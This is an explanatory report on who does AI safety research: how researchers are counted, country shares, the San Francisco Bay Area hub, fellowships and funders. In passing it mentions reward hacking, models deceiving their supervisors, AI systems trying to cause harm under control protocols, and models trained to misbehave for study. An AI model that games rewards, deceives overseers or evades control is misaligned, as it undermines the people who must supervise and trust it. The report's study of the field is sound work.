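# Who does AI safety research, and where: the geographic and demographic composition of the field

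## Deciding who counts as an AI safety researcher

AI safety research is work on preventing serious harm from capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Much of it is technical. Alignment researchers try to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it reaches its outputs. Evaluations researchers test what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it deceives the people supervising it. Other researchers work on governance, meaning the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that might reduce the risks. The composition of the field covers where all these people live and work, as well as their gender, ethnicity, age, education and social class.

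AI safety is a young field, which Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin). In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned such worries into an agenda for engineers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted), scalable oversight (people must supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check), safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift (a system keeps working on data unlike the data it learned from). Five years later the field still had no conference of its own, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), although the big machine-learning conferences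 regularly held workshops on it.

Researchers disagree about which harms the word "safety" should cover. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two views. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any kind from AI, so a study of racial bias in hiring software can count. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that many researchers would agree with the broad view if asked but apply the narrow one in practice. They argue for the broad view, partly because the boundary of a discipline affects who is considered an expert and who gets a voice in policy. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) similarly argue that defining the field by existential risk may exclude people who work on safety for other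 reasons.

Research on discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions is usually called AI ethics, and it has its own conferences and largely its own researchers. Roytburg and Miller analyzed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of co-author links were between authors in the same category. The two fields probably overlap more than that figure suggests, since about half of the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) had papers that matched keywords from both.

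### Employer, output or self-description

AI safety researchers can be counted by employer, by output or by self-description. All three rules can be tested on a hypothetical computer scientist at a state university who studies why image classifiers fail on photographs from foggy or snowy days. Her subject is robustness, one of the problems listed in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". She has never worked at a safety organisation and calls herself a machine-learning researcher.

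Counting by employer means listing safety organisations and adding up their staff. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, did this for about 70 technical organisations and nearly 50 others, and estimated a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers make one). McAleese read team pages and LinkedIn profiles, looked at what each organisation had produced, and then guessed its staff numbers intuitively. The count included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. This rule excludes the robustness researcher, because her employer is a computer science department. She would count if she did the same work in a listed group, such as Sharon Li's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The rule also misses company staff who work on safety only some of the time, a weakness McAleese acknowledges.

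One way to identify AI safety researchers is to collect papers on AI safety and count everyone who wrote them. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has one of the broadest rules for which papers qualify. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines the field as research on making AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects, and it explicitly includes robustness to noisy or corrupted data. Someone who studies that kind of robustness therefore counts as an AI safety researcher. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023.

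Even under output rules, she might not count as a safety researcher. ETO treats an article as less likely to qualify if it relies on benchmark gains, which robustness papers often report. CSET's older study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched for robustness papers by keyword but left out "distributional shift" because people use the phrase throughout machine learning. A paper on foggy photographs might well contain that phrase and none of the keywords. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, dropped any whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, so the same experiment could be included or excluded depending on how its introduction was written.

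Rules based on published output also miss people who clearly belong to the field. ETO ran its classifier only on English-language articles, and its guidelines make policy research unlikely to qualify, so a full-time governance researcher may not be counted. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out posts on online forums, where some safety researchers publish much of their work. The count also depends on how many papers someone must have written to qualify as a researcher. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 9,634 authors had written only on the safety side, but 1,233 of them had two or more papers.

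Counting people by how they describe themselves leaves the decision to the researcher. Google Scholar lets authors list research interests on their profiles, and McAleese found 45 people with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. A survey that accepts whoever replies works in much the same way. A robustness researcher who adds a safety tag to her profile starts being counted, even if her work hasn't changed. Some people have reasons not to add the tag. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe researchers who build safe and responsible systems but do not share the philosophies or the existential-risk narrative that others associate with the term "AI safety".

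The employer and output rules overlap less than one might expect. Of about 950 AI safety papers from two of the largest machine-learning conferences of 2026, only some 150 had a traceable tie to a known safety organisation, fellowship or funder. A claim such as "most safety researchers live in California" could therefore be true under the employer rule but false under the output rule, and it is hard to judge until its author says which rule they used.

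### Where safety researchers work

Most of the organisations on McAleese's list are frontier labs, non-profits, university groups or government bodies. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The non-profits include METR, which measures what models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping an AI system under control even if it tries to cause harm. A university group is usually a professor with doctoral students. The government bodies test models or research their risks; people often call them AI safety institutes, though several have changed their names.

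| Kind of employer | Examples, with McAleese's 2025 estimates of full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Frontier labs (technical staff only) | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
| Non-profits | METR 31, Fund for Alignment Research 15, Redwood Research 10 |
| University groups | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Bau's interpretability group 12, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University 10 |
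| Government bodies | UK AI Security Institute 75, European AI Office 50, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10 |

There are also start-ups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire with 29, and a few people who work alone. The lab figures are the least reliable. A reader of McAleese's post put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and some lab staff are hard to classify. In late 2025 MATS, a fellowship programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that labs separate safety research from building safety measures into products, for which they rely heavily on engineers they already employ. Whether these engineers count as safety researchers again depends on the definition used.

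### The way in

People usually enter the field by taking an online course or joining a student group, then doing a fellowship (a paid, mentored research programme lasting some months), and then getting a job. MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) runs one of the largest fellowships, in Berkeley and London, and its admissions data are the most detailed public record of who tries to enter the field.

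An applicant to MATS chooses one or more research tracks and fills in a general form. Later stages can include questions from particular mentors, a programming test and a short work trial. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant reports spending 22 hours on all of this without getting an offer. At that time, each mentor's stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* explains that the program switched to a central review for summer 2026. Each cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

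Fellows spend about ten weeks on a research project under a mentor. For autumn 2026, MATS offered mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, among others. It also offered a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. MATS now runs three cohorts a year and reports that about 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. Because mentors shape the projects, fellowships also influence what newcomers study. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg likens each project to a bet by a senior researcher.

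Labs and policy institutes run fellowships too. Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from their time there. GovAI, a governance institute, had a UK cohort from January to April 2026, whose members came from a range of professions and disciplines, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). Most of the entry programmes in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) require neither a doctorate nor earlier machine-learning publications. OpenAI lists robustness among the priority areas of a pilot fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The imagined researcher could have applied, and with a place she would have counted as a safety researcher by almost any rule, at least while the fellowship lasted.

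An estimate from spring 2026 put that year's graduates of research fellowships at 2,000 to 2,500. Some people go through two or three programmes, so there are more graduations than individual graduates. Many programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, but an acceptance rate depends on who counts as an applicant. For summer 2025, MATS accepted 4.3% of everyone who entered the first stage and about 7% of those who completed every stage. Part-time programmes can be easier to enter. SPAR, one of the best known, accepted around 18% of applicants in one cohort.

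Even allowing for some double counting, a year's fellowship graduates may outnumber all the staff on McAleese's list. Including current fellows will probably make the field look younger and more like the applicant pool than counting only employees would.

There are too few senior people to take these graduates on. The managers whom MATS interviewed said that each experienced researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision. They trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague who has worked with them, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Fellowships are valuable largely because they let an employer watch someone work for months, and people without a place have few ways to earn a recommendation from someone who has worked with them. The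 hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* likewise wanted people who could lead work independently from the start.

*New talent is coming to AI safety* includes the accounts of 13 people, with 15 years of experience on average, who described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. They came from technology, policy, law and other fields. Most were probably not candidates for senior research posts, so the field could be short of mentors and still be hard for them to enter. Their difficulty suggests that experience gained elsewhere transfers poorly.

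### Effective altruism and the rationalist community

Much of the early field came from two overlapping communities, which still influence who hears about AI safety and who funds it.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and then act on their conclusions. It developed around Oxford from about 2009. Many of its first members gave to global health charities, but a growing number concluded that existential risk deserved priority, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and that AI was among the largest such risks. The movement brought the field money as well as people. In 2024 Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* linked the field to effective altruism through Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose charity Open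 Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had given CSET over $100 million. ETO, one of the main sources of figures on the field's output, is part of CSET and so has had backing from the field's largest philanthropic funder.

The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky started in 2009 for essays on how to reason well. He had helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and he argued on the site that a machine much more intelligent than people would be extremely dangerous. Some of the first safety researchers were readers who found this argument convincing. Researchers still publish and argue on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, so a count of journal and conference papers undercounts this part of the field in particular.

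The best rule for deciding who counts as an AI safety researcher depends on whether one wants to know who is in the field, whether its composition matters, or what can be changed. Someone who wants to know who sets research priorities should count by employer, starting with the staff of labs, institutes and large non-profits. Testing whether the mix of people affects which risks get studied requires data on papers as well as people. Those who run or fund a programme have most influence over who applies and who gets in, so comparing the applicant pool with the people selected is often more useful to them than any figure for the whole field.

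## Counting the field and finding what each count misses

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so estimates of their number rely on lists of organisations, collections of papers, or voluntary surveys. Each method leaves out different people, and for some countries and companies the results differ by a factor of seven or more.

### Lists of organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated in September 2025 that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese had estimated 300 and 100, respectively, for 2022. McAleese found organisations using Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds.

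The first version of the technical table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. A reader pointed this out, and the corrected table has a single row with 30. Its rows add up to 629, but the bottom line still gives the old total of 645. McAleese records three of the organisations as having closed in 2024, and without their 25 people the total is 604.

Some of these people don't do research. The technical table includes 48 staff of MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which mainly train or host researchers. The other table includes 79 people at organisations that McAleese classes as advocacy, such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and 15 people at the funder Open Philanthropy. A count of researchers alone would exclude most of these roughly 140 people.

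The more serious objections concerned people the estimate had left out. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that McAleese had estimated only the number of people at AI safety organisations, which is smaller than the number who work on AI safety. Many academics work more or less entirely on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The estimate also omitted Chinese groups, including some that describe themselves as AI safety groups. The table listed 10 people at the researcher's own centre, which had about 18, and the corrected version still lists 10. McAleese agreed that the estimate was a stand-in for the size of the field and considered adding a category for everyone else.

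Counts can also be too high. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the governance of very powerful AI, and the rest covered ethics and the humanities. McAleese accepted that the figures for broad institutes like this might be overestimates.

One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. McAleese's 2022 estimate of the number of technical researchers in 2016 was under 50, and the 2025 estimate for that same year was over 100. If people often appear in the data years after they start, the current figure is probably too low as well. The reader suggested raising it by 50 to 100%, which would give 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. However, part of the revision comes from a change in method. The 2022 model assumed that each organisation began with one person and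 grew steadily, while the 2025 model gives every organisation its present staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. The reader's correction is therefore probably too large, though the current figure is likely still too low.

The two totals are also a poor measure of growth. Going from 100 to 500 people in governance and advocacy in three years would mean growth of about 70% a year, but McAleese's fitted rate for that group is about 30%, which implies around 230 people in 2022. The true 2022 figure was probably lower, because the fitted model ignores hiring by existing organisations. Still, some of the apparent fivefold rise must come from a longer list of organisations. The technical figures are more consistent. The fitted rate of 21% implies about 340 people in 2022, close to McAleese's estimate of 300 at the time.

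### Collections of papers

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards at three of the largest machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety.

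| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Most of the rise came after 2023. Some of it could reflect a change in how people write, because adding a sentence about misaligned AI to an abstract may change how the paper is classified. The definition of safety is narrower than ETO's, and the work of the researcher with the foggy photographs would probably count as reliability instead. Papers on deliberate attacks against models do count as safety, including 298 under adversarial robustness alone.

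A second step searched the full text of the safety papers for known safety organisations, fellowships and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available text did, or 16%. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the share by only one or two percentage points. Many of the other 84% presumably come from university researchers with no link to the safety community, but papers from a dedicated safety group in Seoul or Shenzhen would also be included if the group wasn't on the list of organisations. In either case, much of the growth in published safety research comes from people whom a list like McAleese's would miss.

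Counts of conference papers in turn miss some of the people on the organisation lists. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, Redwood Research's main subject, and only 5 are about model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the behaviour. Most work in these areas probably appears outside conferences.

Rankings of organisations depend heavily on who gets credit for joint work. If only the lead organisation gets credit for each paper, MATS comes first with 48 papers, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If every affiliation counts, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51, because lab researchers often mentor or join projects that others lead. The counting rule for Mila was also looser than the one for companies, which raised its position.

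Counting researchers from their papers is harder. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand, kept papers that matched at least one, and used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. The remaining papers had 20,690 authors, almost 19 times McAleese's 1,100, but the two numbers measure different things. About 46% of the papers were purely about ethics, and the total includes anyone who co-wrote even one paper, whereas McAleese counts full-time equivalents.

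Other collections start from a list of organisations and so share its gaps. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing set of safety papers with work from 35 labs and some individual authors, chosen from the references in earlier publications, so it is likely to miss researchers whom earlier authors overlooked. The labs include Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. A single count can also mix different units. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) used a language model to judge 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. A company that publishes its safety work as blog posts and its other research elsewhere would seem to devote more of its research to safety than it does. *Whose Safety?* (2026) has a larger collection of 69,290 papers, but it stops at 2025 and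 mainly measures what the papers are about.

### Articles by country

ETO is the broadest source on the geography of published work. It counts 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at a US organisation (21% of the total) and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one (12%). Germany has 5%, the United Kingdom and India 4% each, and Canada 3%. Over the period, output grew by 1,481% in India, 365% in China and 66% in the US.

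To select the articles, ETO first had CSET staff label a set by hand. The team then wrote rules, based largely on keywords, and kept those with a precision (the share of selected articles that belonged) of at least 74%. It used these rules to label a much larger set, trained a classifier on that set, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in ETO's database. The result is a fairly noisy estimate, and ETO presents it as such.

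An article counts once for every country where at least one author is employed. ETO's *Documentation* gives the example of a paper by two people at the University of Texas and one at the University of Tokyo, which counts once for the US and once for Japan. A country with one of a paper's twelve authors gets the same credit as a country with the other eleven. Because country is based on employer, a Chinese citizen at a Texan university counts for the US. The counts show where research happens and can't be used to estimate researchers' nationality or ethnicity.

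Some articles have no information on their authors' employers. These articles count toward the total but not toward any country, so every country's share is too low. The shares of the top ten countries add up to only about 57%, even though papers with authors in several countries are counted more than once. The rest are articles from other countries and articles that ETO could not place, in unknown proportions.

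Comparing ETO's releases is risky. The previous one, which covered 2018 to 2023, put China's share at 12% and the US share at 30%, nine points higher than in the newer release. Thirty percent of about 45,000 articles is roughly 13,500, but the newer release has only 11,829 American articles, even though it replaces 2018 with the much more productive 2024. A real decline in the US share could not have reduced the number of American articles while American output was growing. The classifier, the underlying database or the records of authors' employers probably changed between releases.

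### Surveys of volunteers

Lists and papers give little information on age, background or opinions, so people who want it usually run a survey. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported on about 125 alignment researchers. They worked for AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, and recruited nearly all of the participants through a LessWrong post linking to a Google form. They promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent. The donations they list total $3,720, enough to cover 93 respondents, so up to a quarter of the sample may not have been eligible.

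About 40% of respondents had been in the field for two years or more, and 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Some respondents named their employers, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, but not Google DeepMind, the government institutes or the Chinese universities.

The survey has no response rate, because nobody knows how many researchers saw the post. A rough ceiling is possible. Working back from McAleese's 604 at 21% a year gives about 500 technical researchers in 2024, so if all 125 respondents were among them, a quarter of the field answered. The true share of any group in the field is then

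share in the field = 0.25 × share among respondents + 0.75 × share among everyone else.

About 60% of respondents had less than two years in the field. Established researchers may spend less time on LessWrong, so the share among non-respondents could plausibly be only 30%. Newcomers would then be a minority of the whole field, at about 38% (0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 30%). McAleese's count is probably too low, so the real response rate was probably below the 25% used here.

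Recruiting more respondents from the same website would not fix this. The Effective Altruism Survey is much larger but also depends on volunteers. MATS's admissions data are less affected because every applicant has to fill in the form, but they cover applicants to one programme, not working researchers.

### China's share under different rules

China shows how far the choice of count can change an answer.

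| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Full-time equivalents at technical safety organisations, 2025 | 10 of 604 (1.7%) |
| The same, with governance and advocacy organisations | 45 of 1,093 (4%) |
| English-language safety articles, 2019 to 2024 | 6,772 articles (12%) |
| The most cited tenth of those articles | 916 articles (16%) |

The 10 people in the first row are Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, the only Chinese entry in McAleese's technical table. The second row adds 35 people at four organisations, including Concordia AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. China's share more than doubles from the first row to the second, even though the rows only crudely divide technical work from other work.

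Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the definition of safety. ETO includes work on explainability, bias and noisy data, which large computer science departments produce a lot of. It counts 588 articles from Tsinghua University and 494 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but neither institution is in McAleese's technical table. Many of the articles' authors would not say they work on AI safety in McAleese's sense.

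The counts also depend on the search method. China had at least 11 key groups doing technical safety research by 2024, most of them at universities. If the Peking group is one of them and the other ten also had ten full-time members each, adding them would raise China's share of the technical list from 1.7% to about 16% (110 of 704). This is only an illustration, since a better search would find more groups in other countries too, but a handful of missing groups could change the 1.7% figure substantially. ETO's 12% is probably too low for the work it tries to cover, because ETO leaves out articles without an English title or abstract and doesn't assign those without a known employer to any country.

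The low figure is a reasonable guide to the people whom English-speaking funders and hiring managers already know, while 12% is a better guide to where researchers work on making AI systems reliable in a broad sense. Neither measures China's share of research on catastrophic risks. The conference count has a suitable scope for that, but it assigns papers to organisations and funders rather than countries.

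### How to judge a figure

For most claims about the field, it is enough to check the population, the boundary, the response rate and the date. These checks can be applied to the rough estimate of safety staffing at AI companies that Olson (2026) published in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

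The figure covers only the staff of four companies. It can support claims about how these companies divide their workforce, but not claims about universities, non-profits or governments, where most of the people on McAleese's list work.

Mentat notes that alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), policy work and trust and safety (dealing with abuse of a product) are different jobs, and that the count doesn't define which of them qualify. Mentat gives roughly 200 safety staff for OpenAI, while McAleese gives 25, including governance. These figures could both be right if the larger one includes people who build safeguards into products. A useful test of a count that comes without a definition is whether it would include a borderline case, such as an engineer who writes filters for a chatbot.

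A survey's response rate is the number of people who answered divided by the number asked. Lists and paper counts have no respondents, but one can still estimate what share of eligible people they include. The simplest test is to take ten researchers or groups that clearly qualify, preferably from different countries, and look them up. The Berkeley researcher did this with a single group and found 10 people where there should have been 18. One can't test Olson's figure this way without the names or job titles behind it.

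These counts go out of date faster than counts of most professions, because the field and the companies are growing fast. Within days of Olson's column, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce during 2026, which would change the 3.4% figure even if nobody left a safety team. At 21% annual growth, the 604 technical researchers McAleese estimated for September 2025 would have become about 770 by December 2026.

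## Measuring how much of the field is in the San Francisco Bay Area

The San Francisco Bay Area includes San Francisco, Berkeley, Oakland and Silicon Valley. It is the largest hub on McAleese's 2025 list of organisations, but most of the people on the list probably work elsewhere. At the larger employers, more than half of the technical staff work in the region, but only about one in seven of the people in governance, policy and advocacy do.

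### The region's share

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives no office locations, so the first step is to assign each large employer to a main office. Some employers, such as OpenAI, appear in both the technical and the non-technical table. Combining their rows gives 19 employers with at least 16 full-time equivalents and six tied at 15. The table below includes all 25, because choosing one of the six to complete a top twenty would be arbitrary. These 25 employers have 651 of the 1,093 people on the list.

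| Main office | Employers and full-time equivalents | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bay Area | Anthropic 40, METR 31, Goodfire 29, OpenAI 25, MATS 20, Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, Constellation 18, AI Objectives Institute 16, Fund for Alignment Research 15, Transluce 15, Open Philanthropy 15 | 244 |
| Elsewhere | UK AI Security Institute 75, European AI Office 50, Google DeepMind 40, GovAI 40, Leverhulme Centre 25, CSET 20, Apollo Research 19, David Krueger's group 15, Ada Lovelace Institute 15, AI Now Institute 15 | 314 |
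| Staff spread over several places | Apart Research 30, Epoch AI 25, PauseAI 20, The Future Society 18 | 93 |

Assuming everyone works at their organization's main office, 37% of these staff (244 of 651) are in the Bay Area. The share is much higher for technical staff (58%, or 203 of 352) than for other staff (14%, or 41 of 299). Many governance groups are based near the governments they want to influence, in London, Brussels and Washington.

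Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but also employs safety researchers in California, while Anthropic, OpenAI and MATS have staff in London. Public staff figures don't break safety teams down by office, so the splits below are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Staff in the Bay Area | Share of 651 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works at the main office | 244 | 37% |
| Half of Google DeepMind's staff are in the Bay Area | 264 | 41% |
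| Half of Google DeepMind's, Apart's and Epoch AI's staff are in the Bay Area | 292 | 45% |
| A third of Anthropic's and OpenAI's staff, and half of MATS's and Open Philanthropy's, are elsewhere | 205 | 31% |

For technical staff alone, the same assumptions give a range of 50% to 67%.

Some Bay Area staff support research without doing any. Constellation, which runs a shared research centre in Berkeley, lists 33 people on its staff page, and most of them run programmes, events or the building. Leaving out Constellation, MATS and the funder Open Philanthropy lowers the Bay Area's share from 37% to 32%.

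The other 442 people on McAleese's list work at smaller organisations, some of which, including Redwood Research, are also in Berkeley. If a quarter of the 442 are in the Bay Area, the region has 32% of the whole list, and if half are, it has 43%. If the list also misses 500 people, all of them outside the Bay Area, the 32% falls to 22%. ETO counts articles using a much broader definition, and the entire United States has only 21% of them, so the Bay Area's share must be a good deal smaller.

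By any of these counts, no more than half of AI safety researchers live in the Bay Area. But most technical staff at the large safety organisations probably work there.

### How the field came to Berkeley and San Francisco

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley in 2005 and later to Berkeley. The move brought it close to technologists and donors who took its ideas seriously, including the investor Peter Thiel. Readers of LessWrong began moving to Berkeley to live near one another, and in 2012 some of them started the Center for Applied Rationality there to run workshops on reasoning.

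Funders and career advisers then came to the Bay Area. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013, and Open Philanthropy grew out of it. 80,000 Hours, an Oxford organisation that gives advice on doing good with a career, spent a few years in Berkeley before returning to England in 2019. While it was there, a student who had read about AI risk could find an employer, a funder and a careers adviser within a few miles.

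OpenAI started in San Francisco at the end of 2015, and the University of California, Berkeley, added an academic group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in 2016. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. McAleese's list gives the same year for the start of Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center, MATS and Constellation, so much of the Bay Area's AI safety establishment is about five years old.

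The companies would probably have chosen San Francisco even if the Singularity Institute had stayed in Atlanta, because the region already had the engineers and the venture capital. DeepMind's history suggests that early contacts in California did not determine where a company would grow. Its founders met Thiel, who became an early investor, through the institute's 2010 conference in San Francisco, but they built the company in London. The earlier community seems instead to have added the dense group of non-profits around the labs.

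### What keeps researchers there

Researchers from different organisations meet at three sites in Berkeley. The largest shared office is Constellation, which hosts over 200 people a week from dozens of organisations, according to its undated job advertisement *Events Coordinator*. An older advertisement, *Site Operations Lead*, puts the number at over 100. The newer figure is close to the 244 staff in the table, although it includes visitors and people from small organisations. Constellation offers desks, research talks, workshops, and weekday lunches and dinners.

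FAR.Labs, in downtown Berkeley, belongs to FAR.AI (formerly the Fund for Alignment Research). It provides lunch, dinner and seminars, and has a room for events of up to 50 people. According to FAR.AI's *Programs*, visitors can work there free for up to four weeks, and longer memberships are priced to cover costs.

Lighthaven, a gated complex of five buildings in a former hotel, is mainly a venue for conferences and residential programmes, including some of MATS's. *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025), published in the New York Times in August, called it a temple to the pursuit of AI. The comparison with a religion is aimed at the rationalists, whose unofficial headquarters is Lighthaven. Some of the region's safety researchers are rationalists, but a doctoral student at Stanford or an engineer at Goodfire may have little to do with them.

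Fellowships bring new people to the Bay Area and usually require them to attend in person. Constellation does not allow remote participation in its *Visiting Fellowship*, which is for people already working full-time on AI safety, and expects fellows to be in the office at least three days a week on average. Astra, its main fellowship for newcomers, lasts five months. In summer 2026, 27 people came to Berkeley for a three-month residency for generalists, including both researchers and people who run projects and organisations. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, some were serving as chiefs of staff at new organisations and others were building a directory of talent for the whole field.

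Some of these visitors stay. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. Astra chose those fellows for their promise, so many might have found such jobs anyway, and the figure doesn't show how many settled in California. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in Constellation's *Programs* that moving to the area permanently and joining Redwood within the following year probably wouldn't have happened without the visiting fellowship. This is more direct evidence that a visit can lead to a job and a move, but it is one person's testimony, and Constellation chose it for publicity.

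The frontier labs also attract researchers to the Bay Area. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR is in Berkeley and Anthropic in San Francisco, so the two staffs can easily meet. But the access depends on an agreement that a lab could also make with evaluators in another country. Being nearby probably matters more earlier, when people at a lab are deciding whom they trust enough to let in.

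Opponents of the labs go there for the same reason. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes the activist Guido Reichstadter beginning a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters.

### The case for one hub

One argument for concentration is that the field is young and small, and much of what its researchers know is not yet in any paper, such as which experiments failed, which results people doubt, and what a lab is likely to build next. Someone who has lunch with the right people may learn in an hour what would otherwise take months to find out. Some information is also too sensitive to publish, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, and people share it more readily with someone they know. Erik Jenner of Google DeepMind recalls hearing ideas at Constellation that later became highly influential in the field and in Jenner's own work.

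Hiring strengthens the argument because safety organisations rely heavily on personal recommendations. A researcher in Berkeley can earn one through ordinary daily contact, and an employer can check it by asking the recommender in person.

In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021), Enrico Moretti found that American inventors patented more after moving to a city with a larger cluster of inventors in their own field. When the decline of the photography company Kodak shrank the cluster in Rochester, New York, inventors there who had never worked for Kodak became about a fifth less productive than similar inventors elsewhere. The general effect of size is modest, as Moretti's estimate implies that doubling a cluster raises an inventor's output by roughly 5%. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, where a useful result may be a warning or an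 evaluation that nobody would patent.

AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994) suggests that the benefits of a cluster depend on how freely people and ideas move between its organizations. It compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Both were large clusters, but Silicon Valley pulled ahead in the 1980s. Saxenian attributes this to its engineers changing firms freely and talking with people at other companies, while the Boston firms kept more to themselves. The safety non-profits in Berkeley resemble the Silicon Valley she describes. The labs resemble it only partly, because their staff change employers often but have to keep much of their work secret. A researcher who moves to be near a lab may gain less from the lab than from the people in a shared office.

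### The case for spreading out

People who favour dispersal can argue that safety research especially needs independence, because its job includes finding the mistakes of powerful companies and of safety researchers themselves. That is harder when everyone has read the same things and eats together. In a small community, the person whose paper deserves criticism may also be a friend, a former boss or a future reviewer of one's grant application. Losing a job there can also mean losing an office, a social circle and perhaps a place to live, so people have more reason to avoid giving offence.

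The rules of the Berkeley institutions give this argument some support. Constellation offers continuing access to established people "in our network" whose work fits its mission. FAR.AI has a $12 million grant from Coefficient Giving to fund outside researchers, but it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications. These rules save time, but they favour people who already have connections. The grants are more geographically spread than the argument might suggest. Of four current grants that FAR.AI describes, one went to a researcher at Berkeley and the others to Santa Barbara, Maryland and Zurich.

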